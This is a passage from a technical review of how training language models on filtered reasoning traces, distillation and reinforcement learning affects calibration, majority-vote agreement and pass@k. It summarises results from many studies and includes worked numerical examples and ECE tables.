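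Li and colleagues conclude that trace training gives the strongest signal for early stopping. Its lead on the competition problems is modest, with a gain of 8.1 points on AIME 2024 against 5.7 for on-policy distillation. On MATH500, distillation gained more, 6.6 points against 4.6. The reinforcement-learned model peaked at 25.1% on AIME 2024 with half of the tokens and fell to 22.9% with 30% of them. The discussion of this stage covers only the three newly trained models, so it doesn't show whether trace training improved on the starting model.

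Some of the gain may also come from trace length. A longer trace has more windows that could fall below the threshold, so the rule tends to keep short traces. If wrong solutions are longer than right ones, as they often are, stopping would raise accuracy even if the score itself carried little information. Comparing this rule with one that stops traces based only on length would separate the two effects.

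### Choosing among finished traces

Selecting by confidence after the traces were complete lowered the trace-trained model's average accuracy from 59.8% with all traces voting to 54.4% with only the most confident tenth. It raised the reinforcement-learned model's average by 5.4 points. These averages exaggerate the contrast because the largest changes came from small benchmarks. The trace-trained model lost most on AMC 2023, where it fell from 87.5% to 74.5%, a difference of about five problems. More than half of the reinforcement-learned model's average gain came from AIME 2025, where it rose from 29.3% to 40.7%. On MATH500, the one large benchmark, the trace-trained model still lost 2.2 points and the reinforcement-learned model gained 3.5.

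Despite losing to the full vote, the score still favours correct traces after trace training, though much less than after reinforcement learning. An average trace is a fairer baseline, because the full vote has ten times as many traces and agreement among them is itself a strong sign of correctness. On AIME 2024, the trace-trained model's most confident trace was right 26.7% of the time, against 18.8% for its traces in general. On MATH500, the figures were 78.4% and 68.5%. On AMC 2023, choosing the most confident trace raised the trace-trained model's accuracy from 52.8% to 64.5% and the reinforcement-learned model's from 53.2% to 85.5%.

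Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method rewards. Cross-entropy trains the student to write like its teacher at every step, so its finished traces resemble one another, and the mean scores of correct and incorrect ones overlap. On AIME 2024, the trace-trained model's correct traces had a higher mean score than its incorrect ones through most of the solution, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. After reinforcement learning, the scores of correct and incorrect traces were almost indistinguishable at first, then separated once the model had settled on an approach. Correct traces clustered at high scores, and many incorrect ones formed a tail of lower scores.

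The overlap was measured, but its cause is less certain. Li and colleagues did not measure how closely the student's traces resemble one another or the teacher's, nor did they report the teacher's scores. If the teacher, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, gives similar scores to its right and wrong traces, the student may have inherited the overlap rather than acquired it by imitating correct solutions.

The model trained by on-policy distillation had the same teacher as the trace-trained model but learned from its own solutions, both right and wrong. Selecting its most confident tenth still lowered accuracy by 5.0 points, almost as much as for the trace-trained model, so this kind of loss can occur without a correctness filter. There was no run on unfiltered teacher traces, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect in ordinary supervised training.

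The on-policy model's scores also changed direction within a trace. Early on, correct solutions had the higher mean score on AIME 2024, but later the incorrect ones overtook them. To exploit such patterns, Li and colleagues averaged the score only over the part of the trace where it seemed reliable. For reinforcement learning they used the last 40%, which raised the vote of the top tenth from 62.8% to 63.3%. For on-policy distillation they used the first 60%, which raised it from 53.5% to 55.0%. For the trace-trained model they used the last 40%, where its scores separated best, and accuracy barely moved, from 54.4% to 54.5%. Poor choice of position therefore doesn't explain that model's weakness. (They chose these sections using AIME 2024, which is also one of the four test sets.)

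Li and colleagues' experiment covers only mathematics and one seven-billion-parameter model. The model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show how any of the three methods would change a base model's token probabilities.

### Matching the teacher and matching the data

A test of overconfidence needs probabilities, and Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) report such a test for simpler students in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained language models on ordinary web text and measured how often the most likely next token was the one that came next. Their teachers were well calibrated by this standard, with an ECE between 0.4% and 0.6%. They then trained one group of 198-million-parameter students to match the teacher's full distribution over next tokens, and another to predict only the teacher's most likely token.

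The students trained to match the teacher's full distribution were well calibrated against the real text. Those trained on the teacher's top choice were overconfident about the real text, but well calibrated as predictors of the teacher's top choice. When such a student gave a token a probability of 90%, the teacher ranked that token first about 90% of the time, but it was the real next token less often.

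When Busbridge and colleagues increased the training text from about 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, students trained on the teacher's full distribution became better calibrated against the data. Students trained only on the teacher's top choice became better calibrated against that choice but worse against the data. Adding more examples can't correct this kind of overconfidence, because it teaches the student to match the teacher's top choice rather than the data.

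Filtered reasoning traces lie between these two kinds of training. A trace contains one sampled token at each position. Over many samples, each token appears as often as the teacher's probability implies, so plain sampling has the same ideal target as the full distribution, with more noise. The filter then changes the frequencies. If the text so far is s and the next token is v, Bayes' rule gives the share of v among the kept traces:

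q(v | s) = p(v | s) × P(correct | s, v) / P(correct | s).

Tokens that more often lead to a correct answer become more common. If every possible next token is equally likely to lead to a correct answer, the filter has no effect at that position.

Suppose the teacher gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and these tokens lead to a correct answer 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. The table shows the probabilities a student should learn from each kind of training. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely, so the table also includes a temperature of 0.6 with the same success rates.

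| Training target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's full distribution, or unfiltered samples | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Filtered samples | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Filtered samples at temperature 0.6 | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Teacher's top choice | 100% | 0% | 0% |

As in the earlier filtering example, accuracy would also rise, here from 60% to 63%, if each token kept its success rate, so the higher probability for A isn't automatically overconfidence. But the student's probabilities would reflect what the teacher writes when it succeeds rather than how often the student will succeed. By analogy with the top-choice students, we might expect a trace-trained model to be calibrated to successful teacher text and overconfident about its own text. Busbridge and colleagues did not test this. Their students were also small and learned to predict web text, where the real next token provides a standard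 that a reasoning trace lacks.

The teacher's low-probability tokens also matter. Busbridge and colleagues found that keeping only the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position raised the student's cross-entropy loss by 0.11 nats. Giving next-token prediction on real text a 30% weight in the loss shrank the difference to within 0.01 nats, presumably because the real text restored some of the rare continuations that truncation had removed. A set of filtered teacher traces contains no independent text that could do this.

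On-policy distillation can keep the teacher's full distribution, and recent work suggests that it can correct a student's confidence in both directions. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one student initially started checks with "wait" more often than its teacher in some contexts and less often in others. Training reduced the discrepancy from 0.079 to 0.003 where the student had been too high, and from 0.192 to 0.015 where it had been too low. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that teacher corrections can reduce overconfidence in individual tokens. By point estimates, its proposed loss had the best combination of accuracy and answer-level calibration among the versions compared. The "wait" result measures agreement with the teacher, and closer agreement improves calibration against the truth only if the teacher checks its work at the right moments.

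### Base models as the reference point

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) are usually cited for good calibration in pretrained models. On multiple-choice questions, the probability such a model gives to an answer letter tends to match how often that letter is right, but later training tends to weaken the match.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated this comparison with newer models on MMLU. It tested each instruction-tuned model with both its chat format and the plain prompt used for the base model. The table shows the ECE of the answer-letter probabilities.

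| Model | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The base model was better calibrated in every pair, although the instruction-tuned one was more accurate. On average, the instruction-tuned model's ECE was 0.158 higher with the chat format and 0.131 higher without it. Gemma 3 4B's ECE of 0.421 almost equals its error rate of 42%, as we would expect if it were nearly certain of every answer.

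The instruct sibling is therefore an easy baseline to beat on token-level calibration, though it was a hard one to beat on abstention. A trace-trained model's answer probabilities could be better calibrated than its sibling's and still be worse calibrated than the base model's.

The format of the question also affects how a model judges an answer it has already seen. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer either as the model's own response or as part of the user's message, then asked whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. Xie and colleagues' token-based self-evaluation scores may depend on the same choice, so they are hard to compare across studies that use different prompts.

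The decline from base to instruct may not come from every stage of later training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models with the same origin: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised instruction tuning, and that tuned version with DPO added. They again measured confidence by agreement among samples, not by token probabilities. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, while the supervised and base models were both better. This supports the likelihood argument but doesn't test it on filtered traces, because the supervised data were general instructions.

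### Answer letters after a long trace

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to reasoning models. They tested base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and GPQA. They measured the probability of the answer letter, which reasoning models gave after writing a trace. The models included R1-Distill-Llama-70B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the teacher in Li and colleagues' experiment.

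Most of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, whether or not it was right. Müller and colleagues call this polarisation and distinguish it from overconfidence. A polarised model that is right 98% of the time has an ECE of about 0.02, but you can't tell from its scores which 2% of its answers are wrong. Rescaling the probabilities can't recover the lost ranking of answers by confidence.

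The reasoning models fell into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early, and their answer probabilities were as polarised as those of the instruction-tuned models. The two R1 distillations and Qwen3 in thinking mode compared several options in their traces, and their probabilities stayed more spread out. Müller and colleagues report that this second group largely kept the calibration of the base models or even improved on it. They suspect that differences in training explain the split, but they regard this as a hypothesis because the developers had not disclosed enough about their methods. The main training step is known for the two R1 distillations, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning existing models on R1's traces. Their results are therefore some of the best evidence that training on traces can leave a model with useful answer probabilities.

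The result from Müller and colleagues conflicts with what Yaldiz and colleagues found in smaller Qwen3 models, where the decision token after a trace almost always had a probability above 0.99. The models and prompts differ, but the method of measurement may matter more. With the prompt that Müller and colleagues chose, reasoning models initially gave the four answer letters only 70% of the probability on average, compared with 99% for instruction-tuned models. The rest went to other tokens, partly because long traces made the models less likely to follow the required format. Müller and colleagues then restricted the output to the four letters and rescaled the probabilities. Some of the remaining spread could therefore reflect uncertainty about the format rather than the answer, but that alone would not explain why the probabilities tracked accuracy.

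The comparison also lacks some relevant models. Müller and colleagues tested a base model (Llama-3.1-70B) and an instruct sibling (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct) for R1-Distill-Llama-70B, but not its teacher, R1. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, they tested neither the Qwen2.5 base model nor its instruct sibling.

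## Does agreement among samples still signal correctness?

An answer token's probability carries little information about the model's uncertainty when the preceding trace has already determined the answer. Sampling agreement, the share of repeated samples that give the same final answer, avoids this problem because the model writes a new trace for each sample, so uncertainty about the reasoning can show up as different final answers. Agreement still helps identify correct answers after a model is trained on correct traces. In the closest available experiment, majority voting was as useful after rejection-sampling fine-tuning as before it. It is much less certain that the size of the majority still matches the probability that its answer is correct.

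### Why right answers win votes

Agreement works as a confidence score because a question usually has many wrong answers and only one right one. Suppose a model gets a maths problem right 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of twelve wrong answers, each 5% of the time. Any single sample is more likely to be wrong than right, but over many samples the right answer is by far the most common. If the model is only guessing, its answers scatter, and even the most common one makes up a small share of the samples.

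Agreement among samples is a poor signal of correctness when wrong answers coincide. Deng and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on a large set of maths problems and found that the variety of wrong final answers rose with the error rate, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since two failures can produce at most two different wrong answers. But on some problems the model failed most of the time and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time, so agreement would be high and misleading.

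### What narrowing does to the vote

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a second problem 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and five other wrong answers 5% of the time each. Sharpening shifts probability towards the outputs a model already favours. We can imitate it by cubing these probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100%. The leading wrong answer rises to about 60%, the right one rises to about 40%, and the other five fall to almost zero. Agreement has risen by about 20 points, but the majority vote is still wrong. Single-sample accuracy has also risen, from 35% to about 40%, so an ordinary accuracy test would show an improvement.

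A correctness filter removes wrong answers to the training questions, however common they are. But on new questions, the student's samples may agree more often on the answer that was already most common, whether or not it is correct.

Sharpening can also improve calibration. Cubing the probabilities in the first problem, which has twelve scattered errors, raises the right answer from 40% to 98%. Before sharpening, agreement is 40% on both problems. If four fifths of a model's questions resemble the first problem, the vote is right 80% of the time, so agreement is 40 points too low. After sharpening, mean agreement is 90%, only 10 points too high. If the questions are split equally between the two kinds, the vote is right half the time, and sharpening raises mean agreement from 40% to 79%, which makes calibration worse. Discrimination improves in both cases because agreement is now higher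 on the problem that the model gets right.

Nakkiran and colleagues make the general point that accuracy under voting depends only on which answer is most common, so a model can be right on every question and still have a high calibration error. The effect of narrowing therefore depends on how often a model's most common answer is wrong. It also depends on how far the narrowing goes, because agreement can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones if nearly every vote is unanimous.

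### Wording, method and final answer

Many reports of lost diversity are not about final answers. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 traces for each GSM8K test problem and measured the share of distinct final answers, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and the similarity of the full texts. Diversity fell on all three measures as supervised training went on.

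The agreement score depends only on the final answers. Ten solutions that reach 42 by ten different methods and ten copies of one solution both score 100%. Variety of method can still matter indirectly, because different methods tend to go wrong in different ways. A model that has settled on one method may repeat the same mistake in every sample.

There is strong evidence that fine-tuning makes a model's responses more alike in wording, but it is of little use for judging whether their final answers agree. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained six models on general instructions with cross-entropy and measured how much the responses to the same prompt overlapped in words and phrases. Overlap rose in 11 of 12 comparisons with the starting model. For Mistral-12B on short writing prompts, it rose from 12.7 to 44.5 on a scale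 of 0 to 100. These were creative tasks, which have no final answer to vote on.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, to find out which stage of training removes variety. Olmo 3's developers released a checkpoint after each stage. The Think line starts with supervised training on about 2.3 million traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line starts from the supervised Think checkpoint and is trained on broader data without traces before the same two later stages. A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

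Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and removed the reasoning before comparing them, so their figures cover only the final responses. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
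| Remaining at the end | 38 | 34 |

Supervised training on traces accounts for almost all the narrowing in the Think line. The broader data in the Instruct line then restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity, and the RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data matters more than the training method, and they blame the narrowing on the use of only two teachers. Their comparison doesn't separate filtered traces from unfiltered ones.

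On GSM8K, a majority vote of 16 samples added 0.4 points to the accuracy of the finished Think model, compared with 24 points for the base model. The Think model had little room to improve, since it was already right 93% of the time with one answer, while the base model was right 56% of the time. For every model, the 16 samples included a right answer on 94% to 97% of problems. A vote can't choose an answer that no sample contains, so it could add at most four points for the Think model and about 40 for the base model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think model's small gain to near-identical correct responses, which give the vote no independent information. But correct responses to a GSM8K problem all contain the same number, however they are worded, so their similarity can't change the vote.

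The same arithmetic helps separate the effect of supervised training on traces from that of later stages. The finished Think model had also been through DPO and reinforcement learning, but accuracy on GSM8K had already reached 92% after the supervised stage. Voting could have added at most about five points then, so most of the fall in the voting gain had already happened, and higher accuracy is enough to explain it.

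A comparison at equal accuracy better supports the worry about narrowing. On the algebra problems from MATH, the Think model with its reasoning suppressed and an RL-Zero model trained on maths both scored about 49%. Voting raised the Think model's score by 7 points and the RL-Zero model's by 15. The RL-Zero model's correct responses were also twice as varied. The Think model could gain less from voting because its errors coincide more often or because its successes are concentrated on fewer problems. However, it wasn't trained to answer without reasoning, so the result may not carry over to normal use.

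Voting lowered accuracy for every model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. This included the base model, so trace training can't be the original cause. These questions resemble the second problem above, where the most popular answer is wrong from the start. But the Think line lost 79% of its diversity on this task, one of its largest losses, and a less diverse model will tend to repeat a misconception more consistently.

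### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

A trace-trained student usually writes long traces in use, and this can change the pattern of errors without any change in the weights. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters with thinking switched on and off, using eight samples per problem on five benchmarks. If a problem has n wrong samples, and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the collision index is

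C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

summed over the different wrong answers. It is the chance that two wrong samples picked at random agree. In the sharpening example with the popular wrong answer, it would rise from 0.41 to 0.98 over many samples.

Thinking raised the index in all ten pairings of model and benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509, and the number of distinct answers across the benchmark fell from 522 to 339. On GPQA, which has only four options per question, it rose from 0.650 to 0.771. Thinking also made the models more accurate, so the two modes failed on different sets of problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index was still higher with thinking in all nine pairings that had enough such problems.

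Overall, voting helped reasoning and non-reasoning models about equally. Althoubi compared four configurations of each kind on MATH-500 and measured the gain from voting as a share of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100%. The share was 0.250 for the reasoning models and 0.249 for the others. In the Qwen3 pairs, thinking made errors more alike but also rarer. The proportion of problems with fewer than half of the samples correct fell from 37% to 14%, which left far fewer problems where a common wrong answer could win the vote.

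Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight model configurations and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat an unweighted vote. In the 8-billion-parameter model, answers whose tokens had higher probability were more likely to be correct with thinking off but less likely with thinking on, so weighting votes by that probability with thinking on could favour wrong answers.

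These results seem to conflict with those of Karouzos and colleagues, who found that suppressing the reasoning in Think models did not restore semantic diversity. But their semantic score compares whole responses, while the collision index compares final answers. Their score for contradiction between responses did rise on maths when they suppressed the reasoning, from 0.70 to 0.87 on GSM8K. They interpret this as a wider range of wrong answers, which fits Althoubi's finding.

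### Conflicting results on pass@k

Many studies of lost variety report pass@k. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased problems with solutions from the MetaMath collection. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. Averaging the last checkpoint's weights with those from the end of the first epoch recovered almost all the lost pass@k and usually raised pass@1.

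An older experiment found the opposite. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning they called ReST-EM. They drew 32 solutions for each MATH training problem from PaLM 2-L, a Google model, and kept up to ten correct ones. The fine-tuned model beat the base model on pass@k for every k they tested, and its lead was usually widest at k = 1. Majority voting over 64 samples per question scored 44.02% before fine-tuning and 48.82% after.

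The method can run for several rounds, and it's unclear from the pass@k comparison how many came before the tested model. But each round fine-tunes the original base model, so the final model has been fine-tuned only once. Later rounds differ in that a better model writes the solutions.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies use different baselines. Dang and colleagues compare late checkpoints with early ones from the same run, while Singh and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. Pass@k could rise in the first epoch, decline over the next nine and still end above where it began.

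The training also differed in ways that could affect variety. Singh and colleagues stopped each round when performance on held-out problems stopped improving, while Dang and colleagues deliberately trained for longer. Chen and colleagues' results with cross-entropy also suggest that repetition lowers pass@k. ReST-EM trained the model on its own solutions, which required a smaller change in its behavior than learning MetaMath's solutions, which came from elsewhere. Many problems in ReST-EM also had several distinct solutions. The models differed greatly in size as well, so the comparison can't show which factor mattered most.

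In another run, closer to modern trace distillation, Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of maths, science and coding questions with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. They then tested it on AIME 2024. Answers became less varied, but pass@16 and pass@32 still improved, though more slowly in the later epochs, while pass@1 rose steadily. Training on a teacher's traces therefore doesn't necessarily reduce pass@k, even over several epochs.

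Varied training data can also make a model's samples more varied. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a model solved each coding problem several times while seeing its earlier attempts, which encouraged it to try something different each time. The researchers then trained it on each solution as if it had been written independently, without removing the wrong ones. Pass@100 rose by 10.8 to 12.5 points on three benchmarks. A competing method applied to the same solutions changed pass@100 by −2.4 to +2.5 points, so using a model's own varied solutions isn't enough by itself.

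The choice of loss matters too. Klypa and Cherednichenko trained three maths models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions, using either cross-entropy or a loss designed to preserve variety. With the second loss, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@k on GSM8K was 88.0% instead of 81.7%, but its average success rate per sample was 46.8% instead of 60.1%. They did not report the models' scores on these problems before this training, so we can't tell whether cross-entropy reduced pass@k.

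Pass@k is a weak guide to agreement because it is most sensitive to right answers that are too rare to win a vote. In the second problem above, the right answer has a 35% share, and pass@16 is above 99% both before and after sharpening. If the right answer were one of those with a 5% share, sharpening would cut pass@16 from 56% to 2%, but the vote would be wrong both before and after. Pass@k can therefore fall a lot with no change in the accuracy of the votes, or stay about the same while the model becomes much more confident in a wrong answer.

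### Voting before and after rejection-sampling fine-tuning

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) reports voting results before and after rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B receives a geometry problem with a written list of the facts in its diagram and must produce a derivation and a numerical answer. Yue and Qu trained it on 4,901 correct traces from 2,556 problems. The table gives results on 386 easy and medium test problems, with the trained model's figures averaged over training runs. Greedy accuracy is accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token.

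| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy | 51.8% | 57.3% |
| Majority vote of 16 | 61.1% | 66.8% |
| Pass@16 | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| Gain from voting over greedy | 9.3 points | 9.5 points |

Voting helped as much after training as before, even though there was less room for improvement. On 184 hard problems, majority-vote accuracy rose from 41.8% to 48.2%. We would expect a smaller gain from voting if training had made wrong answers coincide much more often. Li and colleagues found a large gain from voting after trace distillation, which also suggests that agreement remains useful.

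Yue and Qu used a more selective method than plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning. For each hard problem, they chose up to four correct traces that differed in length and origin, preferring those that a separate verifier model rated highly. This selection may have preserved variety. Training on all the correct traces gave a greedy accuracy of 60.1% with one seed (the setting that fixes the random choices in training), and simpler recipes like this one varied by 4 to 8 points between runs on hard problems. A change of 0.2 points in the voting gain is well within the noise.

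Yue and Qu also found that, on 441 harder problems, doubling the samples from 8 to 16 raised pass@k from 60.3% to 68.9%, but majority-vote accuracy only from 33.1% to 33.6%. Correct answers that appeared only once or twice among the 16 samples were never the majority-vote answer.

A correct answer also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Yue and Qu had GPT-5.4 check 195 selected traces with correct answers, and it judged only 12 to be supported by the given facts. It may have been too strict, since about 12% of its rejections concerned details that the written description left open. Even so, agreement on a number is weak evidence that the derivation is valid.

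### Is the size of the majority calibrated?

A majority vote can become more accurate while its margin becomes a worse estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured this for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, using 50 samples per question. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 had a mean agreement of 0.89 but a majority accuracy of 0.48. The difference of 0.41 equals its expected calibration error, so essentially all of that error was overconfidence. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, which happened on 77% of the entries, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

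The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was better calibrated, and its ECE on GPQA fell from 0.30 to 0.22 when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. The improvement came mainly from majority accuracy, which rose from 0.52 to 0.58, while mean agreement barely changed (0.80 to 0.79). The data came from 53 participants in a graduate course who wrote their own prompts, but a smaller rerun with a fixed prompt and fixed model versions again gave GPT-4.1 an ECE of 0.41. Ding suggests that post-training may have concentrated GPT-4.1's answers without making them more accurate, but the study can't test this because it includes no earlier checkpoint of either model.

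Results for reasoning models are more encouraging. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), agreement over 100 samples matched the maths ECE of a method fitted to labelled answers and had a better overall AUROC. Agreement therefore remains informative in at least some models trained to reason, but this study, too, compares finished models.

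A comparison of agreement before and after training would have to account for changes in formatting. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that training a model to be more consistent raised unanimous agreement from 13.4% to 43.4% of cases. The share of responses with no readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6% over the same training, so some of the increase in agreement may reflect answers that the scoring program could now read.

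Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral comparison comes closest to the missing measurement because their confidence score is a form of agreement among samples. However, the supervised model in that comparison was not trained on reasoning traces. They also found that even base models can lose calibration when they reason step by step, so poor calibration in a student trained on traces may not be caused by that training.

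None of these studies reports the ECE or AUROC of agreement before and after rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so any conclusion about its calibration is an inference. The geometry results suggest that agreement is still useful for choosing an answer after one round. But they don't rule out increased overconfidence, because the majority answer was still wrong on about a third of the easy and medium problems and half of the hard ones. If training increased agreement on those problems as much as on the rest, calibration could have worsened while every accuracy figure improved.

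## Is the cause the filter, the loss or the wording of the traces?

A student trained on filtered traces could become overconfident because the filter removed the wrong answers, because cross-entropy pushed its probabilities too high, or because the traces taught it to write confidently. The evidence is strongest for the loss, since a student's stated confidence depends heavily on the numbers in its training text and on their weight in the loss. The evidence is weaker for the filter, where direct tests find small effects. It is weakest for wording, which can change accuracy a great deal, but few training experiments have measured its effect on calibration.

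To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed. If the filter causes the overconfidence, putting wrong traces back should reduce it even when the total number of traces stays the same. If the loss is the cause, training on the same traces with a different loss should change calibration. If the wording is the cause, training on two sets of correct traces that differ only in how they express doubt should produce models with different calibration. In practice the causes overlap, because wrong traces tend to contain more hedging, so a correctness filter also changes the wording.

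### One loss, several confidence targets

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, kept the loss fixed and changed the confidence that the students learned to state. They sampled 20 traces per TriviaQA question from Qwen3-14B, each with an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. They replaced the stated confidence with a new number and left the rest of the text unchanged. They then fine-tuned the base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 10,000 of these traces for two epochs.

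For one student, the new number came from a probe that used the model's hidden state just before the answer to estimate how likely the answer was to be right. Another student was trained on sampling agreement, and others were trained on the model's success rate on the question or the model's original statement.

The filter in this experiment was a judge model that kept traces whose wording fitted the new confidence number. It did not check correctness, so wrong answers stayed in the data. In one example, the model names York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, when the answer is Glasgow. The trace keeps the wrong answer, but its stated confidence drops from 85 to 66.

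The table gives results on TriviaQA and the average over three other sets of factual questions (EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA Verified), which the students had not trained on.

| Confidence taught | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | Other sets ECE | Other sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-14B) | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Model's own statement | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
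| Success rate on the question | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Probe | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

The students' accuracies were within half a point of each other, so the differences in calibration come from the confidence they stated. The comparison's one flaw is that most of the students were trained with triple weight on the confidence tokens in the loss, but the one taught the model's own stated confidence was not. Without the extra weight, the probe-taught student still had an ECE of 0.033 on TriviaQA and 0.129 on the other sets, so the weighting explains little of the gap between these two students.

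The students differed most where the original model was most overconfident. On the 10% of TriviaQA questions where the original model stated the lowest confidence, its confidence averaged 0.675, but only 14% of its answers were right. On the same questions, average confidence was 0.756 for the student taught the model's own stated confidence, 0.374 for the one taught sampling agreement, and 0.295 for the one taught by the probe.

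Supervised training on selected traces can therefore produce calibrated statements. But ordinary filtered traces contain no wrong answers and no corrected confidence for the student to copy, so they may not have the same effect. Training a student on the model's own statements was the closest to ordinary training on a model's own traces, and that student was almost as badly calibrated as the original model. In that run, training with cross-entropy mostly reproduced the overconfidence already in the text.

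The judge chose traces to suit each confidence value, so the students may have seen somewhat different wording as well as different values.

### Accurate targets that students don't learn

The measured success rate was the most accurate training target. With ten samples per question, its typical error against the model's true accuracy was 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the probe. But on the unfamiliar sets, the student trained on success rates had twice the ECE of the student trained on the probe's estimates.

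To find out why, Xi and colleagues trained two hybrids. One kept the success rates' ranking of the traces but used the probe's less extreme values. Its ECE on the other sets was 0.233, no better than the retrained success-rate student's 0.228. The other used the probe's ranking with the success rates' values, and its ECE was 0.145. Most of the probe's advantage on unfamiliar questions therefore came from how it ranked the traces by their likelihood of being right.

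About 92% of that hybrid's improvement in squared error came from questions that the students almost never answered correctly. The student that was taught success rates stated an average confidence of 0.29 on these questions, although fewer than 1% of its answers were right. In training too, on 104 questions with success rates below 5%, its stated confidence missed the target by an average of 0.27, compared with 0.14 for the probe-taught student.

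Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's estimates are easier to learn because they come from the model's hidden state. The success rate also reflects differences between questions that the hidden state doesn't capture, which a student can only memorise one question at a time. They say their results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, and they tested it only on Qwen. Whatever the reason, a student can remain overconfident on hard questions even when its training data contain many examples of low confidence.

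### A calibrated probability is not a calibrated statement

The likelihood argument applies to next-token probabilities, which can be calibrated even when the confidence a model states is not. Suppose every right answer in the training data has a stated confidence of 1.00 and every wrong one 0.00, and the model can't tell which answers are right in a group where 60% are. Cross-entropy on this group is lowest when the model writes "1.00" with 60% probability and "0.00" with 40%. Its token probabilities are then perfectly calibrated, but it always states certainty that an answer is right or certainty that it is wrong.

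The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time would score 0.24 if it always stated 0.60, and 0.48 if it stated 1.00 at random 60% of the time and 0.00 otherwise.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* includes a test of this. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on maths responses whose confidence targets were

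c = λq + (1 − λ)z,

where q is the model's success rate on the question and z is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. With λ = 0, every target was 0 or 1, and the trained model's Brier score was 0.325, barely better than the starting model's 0.332. With λ = 0.5, it was 0.177. The data still came from correct and incorrect responses, and the loss was the same, so including failures isn't enough if the numbers attached to them are poor.

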